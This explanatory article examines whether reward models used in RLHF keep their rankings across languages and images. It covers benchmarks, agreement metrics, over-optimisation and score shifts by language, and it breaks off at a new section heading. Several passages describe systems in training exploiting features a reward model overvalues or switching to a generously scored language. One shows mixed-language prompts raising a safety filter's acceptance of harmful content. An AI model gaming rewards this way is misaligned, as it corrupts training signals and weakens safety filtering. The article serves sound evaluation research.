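# Do broadly pretrained reward models stay reliable when the language or the image changes?

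## What a reward model is and what robustness asks of it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. During training, the system produces an answer, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system towards higher-scoring answers. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT, which was trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward model grades answers in place of human raters, who could not grade them all.

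Nearly all reward models start from a large pretrained language model, or from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Developers then fine-tune this starting model, called the backbone, on a much smaller set of human preferences, mostly in English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model, and its data were over 96% English. People also apply reward models to other languages, and to images unlike any in the preference data. It is an open question whether the scores remain reliable there, and whether that depends on the backbone or on something else.

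### From a language model to a score

A language model's output layer turns its last internal state, a long vector of numbers, into a probability for each token (a word or word-piece) that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a reward head. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model processes the prompt and response together and the head multiplies the state at the final token by learned weights to give one number, r.

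Some heads have more than one layer. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared heads of different depths on the same vision-language backbone and preference data. On a benchmark of image-based preference pairs, accuracy was 71.2% with a single linear layer, 76.5% with two layers, and 69.1% with four. The five-point gain from a second layer is large for such a small component, so comparing two reward models with different heads is a poor test of their backbones.

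The training data are preference pairs. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a restaurant bill and asks, "Does this bill include a service charge?" Response A is "Yes, it adds 10% for service." Response B is "No, it lists only food and drink." The photograph shows the 10% charge, so an annotator marks A as better.

To learn from such labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, the chance becomes

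P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

If the model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability of the human choice, A, is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If A is three points ahead, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The gradient on each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability, so it is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order and 0.05 for the pair three points apart. Once any feature separates a pair by a wide margin, training on that pair therefore has little further effect on the scores, whether or not that feature is the reason A is better.

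The formula gives a probability because people disagree. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of annotators who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators left out of training 69.6% of the time.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning. The InstructGPT team shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but that fixes only the overall level. The loss doesn't tie the level of scores for Portuguese prompts to the level for English ones.

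### Scalar reward models and judges

A model with a reward head is a scalar reward model. The main alternative is a judge, a generative model that keeps its language output and writes which response is better. Lambert reproduces a typical judging prompt, which has the model compare two answers, give a short explanation, and then output a letter for the winner or for a tie. Developers can prompt an existing model to judge or train one to do so. *RRC* (2026) calls the two types discriminative and generative. There are also hybrids, such as models that write a critique and then pass it to a reward head.

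Reward models have three main uses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each answer generated by the system in training, usually alongside a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. In best-of-n sampling, a system writes n answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Evaluators also use reward models, especially judges, to compare finished systems or filter training data.

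These uses are sensitive to different errors. Best-of-n only needs the reward model to rank one pool of answers correctly, but it always picks the highest-scoring answer, so a single bad answer with an inflated score can become the output. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it optimises against those scores for thousands of steps, so the trained system has many chances to find whatever the reward model overrates.

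Scalar models need little computation to run, since they produce one number and no text. Judges write an argument that a person can check, and *J1* (2025) adds that they can use more computation when judging, by reasoning for longer. Researchers disagree about which type generalises better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes generative models as more robust on data from new sources, while Lambert notes that they tend to trail scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues trained both types under a common protocol and got mixed results. On one image benchmark their reasoning judge beat the scalar model by 79.6% to 49.3% on coding and by 99.6% to 42.9% on safety and bias, but on another benchmark the scalar model led by 75.6% to 71.4%. The output format may not explain the difference, since the judge had an extra stage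 of reinforcement learning and the team attributed its lead in coding and safety mainly to knowledge already in the backbone.

### Three senses of "narrow"

A reward model can be narrow in three ways. Its backbone may have been pretrained on little text, few languages or few images. Its preference pairs may all come from one language, one kind of task or one labelling method. Or it may accept only text.

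A reward model can be broad in its pretraining, preference data or input types without being broad in all three. InstructGPT's reward model had a backbone pretrained on a wide range of internet text, but its preference data were almost all English and it could not take images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models on a broadly pretrained vision-language model and trained each on a single preference dataset, so the models are broad in pretraining and input type but narrow in preference data. Developers can also choose to limit a reward model's input type. Zhang and colleagues point to Mimo-VL, a vision-language model whose developers trained one reward model for text-only questions and another for questions with images.

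Claims that "broad" reward models generalise often mix these senses. A small text-only reward model and a large multimodal one probably differ in pretraining, preference data and input type, so a gain for the multimodal model could come from any of them. A useful comparison of backbones changes only the pretraining and keeps the preference pairs and training recipe fixed.

### Two demands of robustness

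Robustness here requires both invariance and sensitivity. Invariance means that a reward model's ranking stays the same under changes that do not affect which response is better, such as a faithful translation, a paraphrase or a mild blur. Sensitivity means that the ranking changes when a different image or local norm changes the right answer.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) define invariance precisely. If a transformation preserves the meaning of a prompt and its two responses, the response that scored higher before should still score higher afterward. They compare rankings instead of raw scores because few transformations are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around both responses, for instance, makes each slightly uglier but should not change their order. In practice, transformations often do change the order. In their mathematics pairs, the correct solution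 always had its final answer in a box and the wrong one had it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Both scalar and generative reward models were brittle.

The restaurant bill illustrates each requirement. The invented scores below are for a single reward model that gets some changes right and one wrong.

| Change | Better response | Score of A | Score of B | Ranking |
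|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| Question and both responses translated into Portuguese | A | −2.0 | −3.0 | Right |
| Mild blur, charge still legible | A | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| Photograph of another bill, with no service charge | B | 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong |

Translation lowered both scores by 3.5, so their difference and the Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73 did not change. The ranking is therefore invariant, but the lower scores can still cause trouble. If the model applies this drop to Portuguese responses whatever the language of the question, a best-of-n pool with candidates in both languages would rank the false English answer (0.5) above the true Portuguese one (−2.0). The blur also preserved the order, but it reduced the probability to 0.55. A test that counts only correct rankings would not detect this reduction, but reinforcement learning would receive a weaker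 signal.

In the last row, only the photograph has changed. B is now true, but the model still ranks A first. A reward model that ignored images would give the same result, and it would pass every blur test because blurring an image could not change its scores. Invariance tests cannot detect this failure, so sensitivity needs a separate test. On a set of questions where each pair of responses appears once with each photograph, such a model gets one of the two right every time and scores 50%, which is chance.

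A wrong ranking after an image swap does not prove that the model ignored the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine judges by holding the text fixed and editing the image so that a false statement became true. They counted how often the verdict changed and subtracted how often it changed under a harmless re-encoding of the same picture. They argue that this score is not enough on its own, because a judge that fails to detect an edit cannot change its verdict in response. One judge, Llama-3.2-Vision, scored zero on a set of 22 science questions. Yet on the unedited images it rated the correct reasoning above a version with a planted visual error every time. The sample is small, but it shows why a swap test needs a companion test on the original image.

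A judge can also fail when it has the image. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that correctly answer a direct question about an image but, when comparing responses, prefer the one with more plausible wording. In the bill example, such a judge could read out the lines on the receipt and still prefer "Yes, it adds 10% for service" when the receipt has no such line.

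Invariance tests also have a weakness, because they assume that the change should not affect the ranking. Wu and colleagues made some of their paraphrases by translating English into Spanish and back five times, and kept only results that an automatic measure rated similar to the original. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the same meaning. Local norms make the problem harder. Suppose the user of the restaurant photograph asks instead, "Should I leave a tip?" The answer is normally yes in the United States and no in Japan. Translating the question into Japanese does not change where the restaurant is, but someone who asks in Japanese may well be in Japan. Unless the prompt states the location, a change of ranking after translation could be either a mistake or appropriate.

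In some comparisons, neither response is better. If a photograph of a bicycle replaces the bill, both answers are useless, and the reward model should score them equally. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train for this by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and training the model to give each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. They also include pairs whose answers differ in real quality, which the model has to score differently.

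Ties also arise between good answers, and standard accuracy is a poor measure of how a model handles them because it assumes a winner in every pair. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately measure how often a model ranks a better answer above a worse one and how often it gives equally good answers scores within a small tolerance of each other. They asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a question with several correct answers. One widely used reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. A system trained to raise these scores would learn to name Djokovic and avoid Farah, even though both answers are correct.

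### The competing explanations

Five explanations compete to account for when reward models meet these demands and when they fail.

- Pretraining: a backbone that has seen many languages and images already represents the same content in similar ways, so a preference learned in English carries over to the rest.
- Preference data and training method: a reward model learns whatever separates the better responses from the worse ones in its training pairs, including shortcuts that work from the text alone, and it fails where those stop working.
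- Inheritance: each backbone passes on leanings of its own, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found when reward models built on the Llama and Gemma model families differed in the values they favoured even after identical fine-tuning on identical preferences.
- Specialisation: separate reward models for separate languages, tasks or input types judge better than one general model.
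- Size: larger models are more robust whatever their data, and much of what looks like the benefit of breadth is the benefit of scale.

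## How robustness across languages and images is measured

Each of the five explanations predicts different failures, so testing them depends on how researchers measure failure. For languages, researchers usually build a benchmark by translating English preference pairs, which changes the language and is meant to preserve the content. There is no similarly simple way to vary images, so researchers mostly collect new pairs about photographs, charts and screenshots. For both languages and images, they then reduce thousands of verdicts to a few summary numbers, and the choice of number can change which reward model looks robust.

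### An English benchmark in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH* by using Google Translate on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 human-checked English preference pairs. Human reviewers examined the translations, and the team removed pairs with several errors or with concepts specific to English. That left 2,869 pairs in each of 23 languages, divided into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it prefers the translation of the response that was better in English.

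The team tested scalar reward models, judges and implicit reward models. An implicit reward model is a language model trained directly on preference pairs, with no reward head, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, and a response's score is how much this training changed its probability.

All the models did worse outside English. Judges lost 3 points of accuracy on average and 6 at worst. Scalar and implicit models lost more than 8 points on average, and the worst of each type lost more than 13. Much of the drop came from open-ended chat. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the best scalar model in the study, lost 20.8 points on chat and 6.6 on reasoning. Tülu 2 13B, an implicit model, lost 20.4 points on chat and gained 1 on reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, lost only 1.6 points on chat.

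These averages don't show that writing out a verdict makes a model more robust. The judges included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, while the leading scalar models had 7 or 8 billion. One small judge, Gemma 2 9B, also held up well, losing 0.6 points on chat, so size can't fully explain the difference. But Gemma has a different backbone from the scalar models, and the comparison can't separate the effects of model type, size and pretraining.

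Some of the loss also comes from translation quality. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB, an open model that translates less well than Google's, and accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. The judges lost only 3 points on average, so bad translation could account for a good part of that loss.

Accuracy also tended to rise with the amount of text available in a language. Averaged over all models, it ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. It was highest for languages in Latin and Cyrillic scripts and lowest for the Afro-Asiatic and Turkic families, at around 62.5%. The amount of text, the script and the language family overlap heavily, so 23 languages are too few to separate their effects. Arabic is widely written, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the only cause of low scores.

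*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) updates these 2024 scores with newer models on the same 23 languages. A judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 90.8%, against 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study. A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 88.2%, 12 points above the best scalar model of 2024, which was about the same size. Skywork's developers used a multilingual backbone and only English preferences, so a scalar model trained on English-only preference data can still score well in other languages. However, the benchmark has been public since 2024, and some of the gain could come from its pairs appearing in the newer models' training data.

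The CROCO team reports separate scores for six Western European languages but none for English, so the gap between the newer models' English and non-English scores is unknown. Skywork, the scalar model, averaged 90.7% on those six languages, which implies an average of 87.3% on the other seventeen. The Qwen judge averaged 91.3% on the six, which implies 90.6% on the rest. Skywork is still the more uneven of the two, though far less so than its predecessors.

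### A benchmark for images

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 preference pairs, each with an image in the prompt. The pairs cover six domains: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The team calls the benchmark expert-annotated, but they collected new human labels for only the 2,421 pairs on correctness, preference, knowledge and mathematics. The remaining labels come from existing datasets.

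For each knowledge question, the team had one model write ten answers, then picked one whose final answer was right and one whose final answer was wrong. Using a single model kept differences in style small. Three experts then checked the reasoning in the right answer, and the team discarded the pair if a majority found a flaw. This removed 40% of the pairs. For general questions, three annotators judged both responses. After the team rewrote its instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, all three annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a response was correct, up from 61%.

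Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the highest overall score at 72.0%, and GPT-4o scored 71.5%. The team queried these models in December 2024, and their developers have released several generations since, so 72% is weak evidence of how current judges perform. The results by domain are still useful because they show that models with the same overall score can differ widely on specific tasks. Gemini led Claude by 94.5% to 76.8% on social bias, and Claude led by 65.1% to 55.5% on coding.

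The bias questions ask, for example, whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the better response is always "unclear". Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9% on them, far below chance, because it usually preferred a response that guessed. However, a reward model that always preferred "unclear" would score 100% without using the photographs. The LaTeX coding pairs have a similar weakness. The better response is always the original source code and the worse one is always a model's attempt to reproduce it, so a reward model might tell them apart by style alone. High accuracy on image pairs therefore does not show that a model used the images, unless researchers also test it with the images removed.

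Multimodal RewardBench also has no baseline comparable to the English score. A translated benchmark shows the same pair of responses in two languages, so researchers can attribute a changed verdict to the language. Multimodal RewardBench shows each pair with only one image, and a wrong verdict could come from poor vision, missing knowledge or a weak preference model. The benchmark measures how well judges do on images, but not how their rankings change when an image changes.

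### Four summary numbers

The simplest summary is mean accuracy, a model's pairwise accuracy averaged across languages. A large failure in one language can lower it as much as small failures in many. On M-RewardBench, Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B averaged 76.2%, but in Hebrew they scored 75.0% and 64.0%, respectively.

Variance across languages is the average squared distance between each language's accuracy and the mean. It was 0.9 for Gemma and 11.8 for URM, a difference that was not visible in the mean. More than half of URM's variance comes from Hebrew alone, but a model with moderate trouble in ten languages could have the same variance, so readers cannot identify the cause from this figure alone.

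The gap to English is English accuracy minus the average accuracy in the other languages. It can shrink because a model improves in those languages or because it gets worse in English.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, and it needs no correct labels. Researchers treat the judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater. For each item, they work out the share of language pairs with matching verdicts, and they average this over all items to get P. They then calculate Pe, the share of matches that would occur if verdicts came at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is

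κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

It equals 1 when verdicts always match across languages and 0 when they match only as often as chance would produce.

An invented example shows how these numbers can mislead. Three judges each compare the same 100 pairs in English, Portuguese and Swahili. The better response comes first in half the pairs, and each judge picks the first response half the time, so Pe is 0.5. The first judge always prefers the longer response, which is the better one in 60 pairs. The second picks at random. The third is wrong on the same 10 pairs in all three languages, and on 30 more in Swahili.

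| Judge | English | Portuguese | Swahili | Mean | Gap to English | Variance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers length | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Weak in Swahili | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 15 | 200 | 0.6 |

The length judge is perfectly consistent because it gets the same 40 pairs wrong in every language. A system trained on its judgments would learn to write long answers in all three. The random judge is useless, but it has no gap or variance across languages because chance accuracy is the same in every language. The judge that is weak in Swahili looks worst on both measures, although it is at least as accurate as the other two in every language. Publishing the accuracy for each language would prevent most of these misreadings.

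Accuracy on translated pairs and agreement between languages also test only whether a judge's preferences stay the same across languages. If a judge correctly changed which tipping advice it preferred for another country, kappa would fall and the change would count as an error against the translated label.

### Agreement between a judge's verdicts

Fu and Liu (2025) report the best-known measurement of agreement in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had five models evaluate single answers on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to summarisation, together covering 25 languages. The models either labelled each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. To keep the content identical across languages, they used only reference answers, so every answer was correct.

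The reported average kappa is about 0.3, but the plain mean of the values in the results is lower, at 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The highest value was 0.54, for GPT-4o on summaries. Agreement with English verdicts was generally better in European languages such as Spanish and German than in languages with less available text, such as Telugu.

These kappas are hard to interpret because they were computed only on correct answers. On reading comprehension, GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of answers correct and had a kappa of 0.14. Random verdicts in the same proportions would match 95.4% of the time. The actual verdicts matched about 96% of the time, calculated from the published figures. For GPT-4o on summaries, the same calculation gives a match rate of only 79%, even though its kappa is much higher.

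The study still found inconsistency, since a 79% match rate means that a pair of languages produced opposite verdicts on about a fifth of the summaries. But rankings are not necessarily as unstable. A judge needs a threshold to call a single answer correct, and that threshold may be stricter in Telugu than in English. When the judge compares two Telugu answers, a stricter threshold affects both and can leave their order unchanged.

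For rankings, Gureja and colleagues compared each model's verdicts in other languages with its English ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. No model reached full agreement. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B on average but less consistent across languages, so accuracy and agreement can rank real models differently, as they do in the invented example.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) follows up the 2025 study with a balanced test, in which each answer was equally likely to be correct or incorrect. Fu and Lu warn that a judge can be consistent but systematically wrong, so they report accuracy alongside kappa. On XStoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 94.6% and a kappa of 0.29, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an accuracy of 92.5% and a kappa of 0.44.

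Those kappas are lower than they should be if verdicts are balanced and items are matched. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on 5.4% of items on average, its verdicts in two languages could differ on at most 10.8% of them. With yes and no about equally common, kappa would then be at least 0.78. The published value is consistent with a kappa calculated on whether each verdict was right. In that case, 94.6% of the entries would be "right", an imbalance like the one in the earlier study, and two languages would agree on about 93% of items. Either way, a kappa near 0.3 from a strong judge is not evidence that its verdicts are close to random.

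Fu and Lu also asked whether disagreement between languages contains useful information. They counted an item as solved if the judge was right in at least one of several languages. The share of solved items rose as they added languages, and it rose faster than when the judge answered repeatedly in one language. The rise alone proves little, because a judge that flipped a coin in each of four languages would solve 94% of items by the same rule.

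The SEMJ method provides better evidence. The judge translates an item into other languages, evaluates each version, and then reconsiders its answer with the conflicting verdicts and explanations in its prompt. On Wino-X, a test of commonsense reasoning, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67.0% to 72.9%, while reconsidering in a single language reached only 68.8%. The same model can correct some of its errors after seeing its verdicts in other languages, so those errors depend on the language of the question.

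Many researchers who use judges outside English do not check thoroughly for such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned using models as judges. Of these, 33 applied them in multilingual or low-resource settings. The survey found that these 33 studies tended to trust the verdicts too readily and that many relied on a single judge model.

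### Whether the English label survives translation

Anyone who uses a translated benchmark assumes that the better response in English is also better in the translated languages. Gureja and colleagues tested this on a sample of M-RewardBench by asking native speakers which response they preferred. The speakers agreed with the English label on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. After the team filtered and refined the data, agreement rose to between 94.2% and 98.0%.

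The later figures are not an independent check, because they partly reflect discussions between the team and the annotators. Most disagreements were about safety, where annotators had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. That may well be right, because the safety pairs are meant to test refusals. The earlier figures show 13% to 20% disagreement, but it is unclear how much of this comes from changing the language. English speakers given the same brief instructions might also disagree with some labels, and there was no such control group.

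Even a few wrong labels would distort measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 90% in both English and Hindi, and translation reverses the correct label in 4% of the Hindi pairs. Its measured accuracy in Hindi would be 0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 10%, or 86.8%. The model would appear to lose 3.2 points in Hindi even though it was equally reliable in both languages. That is about the average loss outside English that Gureja and colleagues found for judges. Label errors also limit how high scores can go. The best recent average is 90.8%, so a disagreement rate of around 5% could account for a substantial share of the remaining errors.

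Filtering out pairs with concepts specific to English improved the labels, but it also removed some of the pairs whose right answer was most likely to change with the language. As a result, the benchmark is a better test of whether a reward model's preferences stay the same across languages when they should, but a worse test of whether they change when they should. Gureja and colleagues found some cases where the preferred response reversed between English and another language, and they say that the benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences.

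The alternative is to collect preferences from people working in the languages concerned. M-RewardBench includes a small set of this kind, with 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese. Human translators had already scored the translations from 1 to 6, so no label was carried over from English into another language. The easy half pairs the best and worst of five translations, and the hard half pairs two from the middle.

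Models ranked differently on these pairs than on the translated ones. Eurus RM 7B, a scalar model outside the top ten on the translated part, came fourth with 80.0%, behind GPT-4o at 82.5%. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was also within 3 points of the leader. So scalar models do not always trail judges by a wide margin on multilingual material. But comparing two translations involves little open-ended chat, where the scalar models had lost the most, and German and Chinese both have plenty of text. Each combination of direction and difficulty also has only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points within one are mostly noise.

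Larger collections of native preferences would be hard to compare across languages. If Hindi speakers write their own questions, the Hindi pairs may be harder or easier than the English ones, and the gap between Hindi and English scores would reflect both that difference and any weakness in the reward model. Translated pairs avoid this problem by keeping the content the same, but their labels are less trustworthy than native ones because translation can make them wrong.

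### From ranking pairs to guiding training

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark tests a reward model only on responses chosen in advance, whereas a system in training keeps producing new ones. Gureja and colleagues note that it is unknown how M-RewardBench scores relate to the quality of the trained system, and that in English, better reward models have not always produced better systems.

In the CROCO experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model to train EuroLLM-9B in two ways. In the offline version, the reward model scored a fixed pool of responses once, and the team trained on pairs from that pool. In the online version, it kept scoring new responses as training changed the language model. On seven Danish tasks, offline training improved the average by about 0.6 points, while online training left it within 0.2 points of the starting level. The team attributes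 this to online training exploiting features that the reward model overvalued. However, the effect is small, and the online version also had fewer candidate responses per prompt, 16 instead of 64.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem, called over-optimisation, in 2023. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained weaker proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gold score in that study first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, and then declined. K measures how far the distribution of the system's responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling, K is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it is 1.8 when choosing from 16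 responses and 8.0 when choosing from 8,192.

The 2023 study found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random responses then beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, so it can't help a system find anything better than the best of those. This limits the gain to about σ√(2 log 2M). The divergence sets another limit, because a system that moves by K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K responses, for a gain of σ√(2K). Whichever limit is lower applies, so the gain grows as

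√min(log M, K).

Adding data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Under the pure formula, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40%, and then doubling M adds less than 3%. Optimisation should increase no faster than log M, since optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so these results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. For the two larger proxies, √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage when the labels contained no noise. The team selected or reweighted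 responses that a fixed model had already written, and used no human preferences or reinforcement learning.

They did not vary the language or the input type, but the full limit in their theory depends on log(pM), which could change with both. Here M is the number of comparisons and p reflects how much of the preference data is relevant to a new prompt. Suppose that all 300,000 comparisons help with English prompts and only a tenth help with Swahili ones. Then log(pM) falls from 12.6 to 10.3, the attainable gain drops by about 10%, and the amount of optimisation the data can support drops by about 18%. Developers who tuned the length of training on English prompts would then over-optimise in Swahili, and accuracy on fixed Swahili pairs might not reveal this. The real loss could be larger, because the theory treats responses outside the data as simply unknown, whereas a reward model that has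 learned a shortcut may score them confidently and wrongly.

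## The case that pretraining carries reward models across languages

Zhang and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model trained only on English preferences did well in 23 other languages. Supporters of the pretraining explanation credit the backbone for results like this. They argue that if the backbone represents the same content similarly in every language, a reward head that has learned to score good answers highly in English should do the same in Portuguese.

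Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reuse Your Rewards* that a reward model can transfer between languages if two assumptions hold. A response that is good in one language must still be good when translated, and the reward model must understand both languages, which multilingual pretraining should ensure. They consider the first assumption mild, though they accept that it can fail where quality depends on culture. If both hold, developers can save a lot of money, because plain text exists in many languages but preference data require human judgments in each one.

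### When a ranking survives translation

With a linear reward head, the score is r = w·h, where h is the backbone's internal state and w is the head's weights. Suppose A is the better of two English responses and B the worse. The margin between them is

m = w·h(A) − w·h(B).

Translation changes the two states by d(A) and d(B), so the margin becomes

m′ = m − [w·d(B) − w·d(A)].

The ranking stays the same if m is larger than the term in brackets, which is how much more translation raises B's score than A's. A shift common to both responses cancels, however large it is. A change in h perpendicular to w does not affect the score, so h can also encode the text's language without changing the ranking.

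The table extends the restaurant-bill example to two more languages, again with invented scores.

| Version | Score of A | Score of B | Shift of A | Shift of B | Margin | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 0.5 | – | – | 1.0 | Right |
| Portuguese | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | Right |
| Turkish | −2.0 | −2.4 | −3.5 | −2.9 | 0.4 | Right |
| Swahili | −2.0 | −1.8 | −3.5 | −2.3 | −0.2 | Wrong |

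A's score falls by 3.5 in all three translations, but only the Swahili ranking is wrong, because there the two shifts differ by 1.2, which is more than the English margin of 1. A pair with an English margin of 3 would have kept its ranking under the same shifts. The cancellation is exact only for a linear head, since a two-layer head can move the two scores by different amounts for the same change in h.

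Similar algebra shows how a preference learned in English can reach another language. If p is the probability that the model gives to the human choice and η is the learning rate, one training step on the English pair adds η(1 − p)(h(A) − h(B)) to w. The margin of the Portuguese pair, with states h′(A) and h′(B), then changes by

η(1 − p) (h(A) − h(B))·(h′(A) − h′(B)).

The Portuguese margin grows if the direction from the worse response to the better one is similar in both languages. If the two directions are at right angles, the English step leaves the Portuguese margin unchanged. The directions can be similar even if the two languages' states occupy different regions of the backbone's internal space. This calculation ignores changes to the backbone, which training usually updates along with w.

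Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a reward model's internal state carries preferences across languages. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained scalar and implicit reward models from the same six language models on the same preference data. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the scalar models were more often the more accurate of the two. A scalar model's score depends on a response mainly through the internal state, while an implicit model's score depends more on the specific tokens. Training an implicit model to favour a response can therefore leave the score of its translation unchanged, or even lower it. But the implicit models did as well or better on new subjects, namely mathematics and code.

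### Scores that shift while rankings hold

In real reward models, the common shift can be large. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four scalar reward models and four judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. For the scalar models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. English had the lowest average, while Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top.

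One test question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", where the better response challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. A Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. On safety questions, the model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off score for all languages, however, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A safety filter that used this cut-off would let through more harmful text in Ukrainian.

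The cause of the upward shift is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tend to rise with the backbone's uncertainty about the text, but a response's language still predicted its score after they controlled for uncertainty. A fixed bonus for each language would not change how responses in that language rank against each other, but a bonus that grows with uncertainty could, because some responses are less predictable than others.

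Whether a common shift matters in training depends on which scores the algorithm compares. The shift cancels if all the answers being compared are in one language. This applies to both best-of-n sampling and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

The shift does matter if the algorithm subtracts one average from a batch of prompts in several languages. Suppose English answers average 0, Hindi answers average 4, and the batch contains equal numbers of each, so the batch average is 2. A below-average Hindi answer that scores 3 is one point above the batch average, while an above-average English answer that scores 1 is one point below it. Training would reinforce the Hindi answer and discourage the English one. Some algorithms instead learn to predict the expected score for each prompt, which can correct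 for the difference between languages.

Another risk is that the system in training could raise its score by switching to a language that the reward model scores generously, as Zhou and colleagues warn. Preference pairs can also mix languages. Zhang and colleagues built pairs for CROCO with the better response in one language and the worse in another. If the winner of such a pair were chosen by raw score, the label could depend on the language rather than the quality of the responses.

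Setting a separate cut-off for each language only partly solves the problem, because it depends on identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues put English text around harmful Hindi content, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

### Borrowing a reward model from another language

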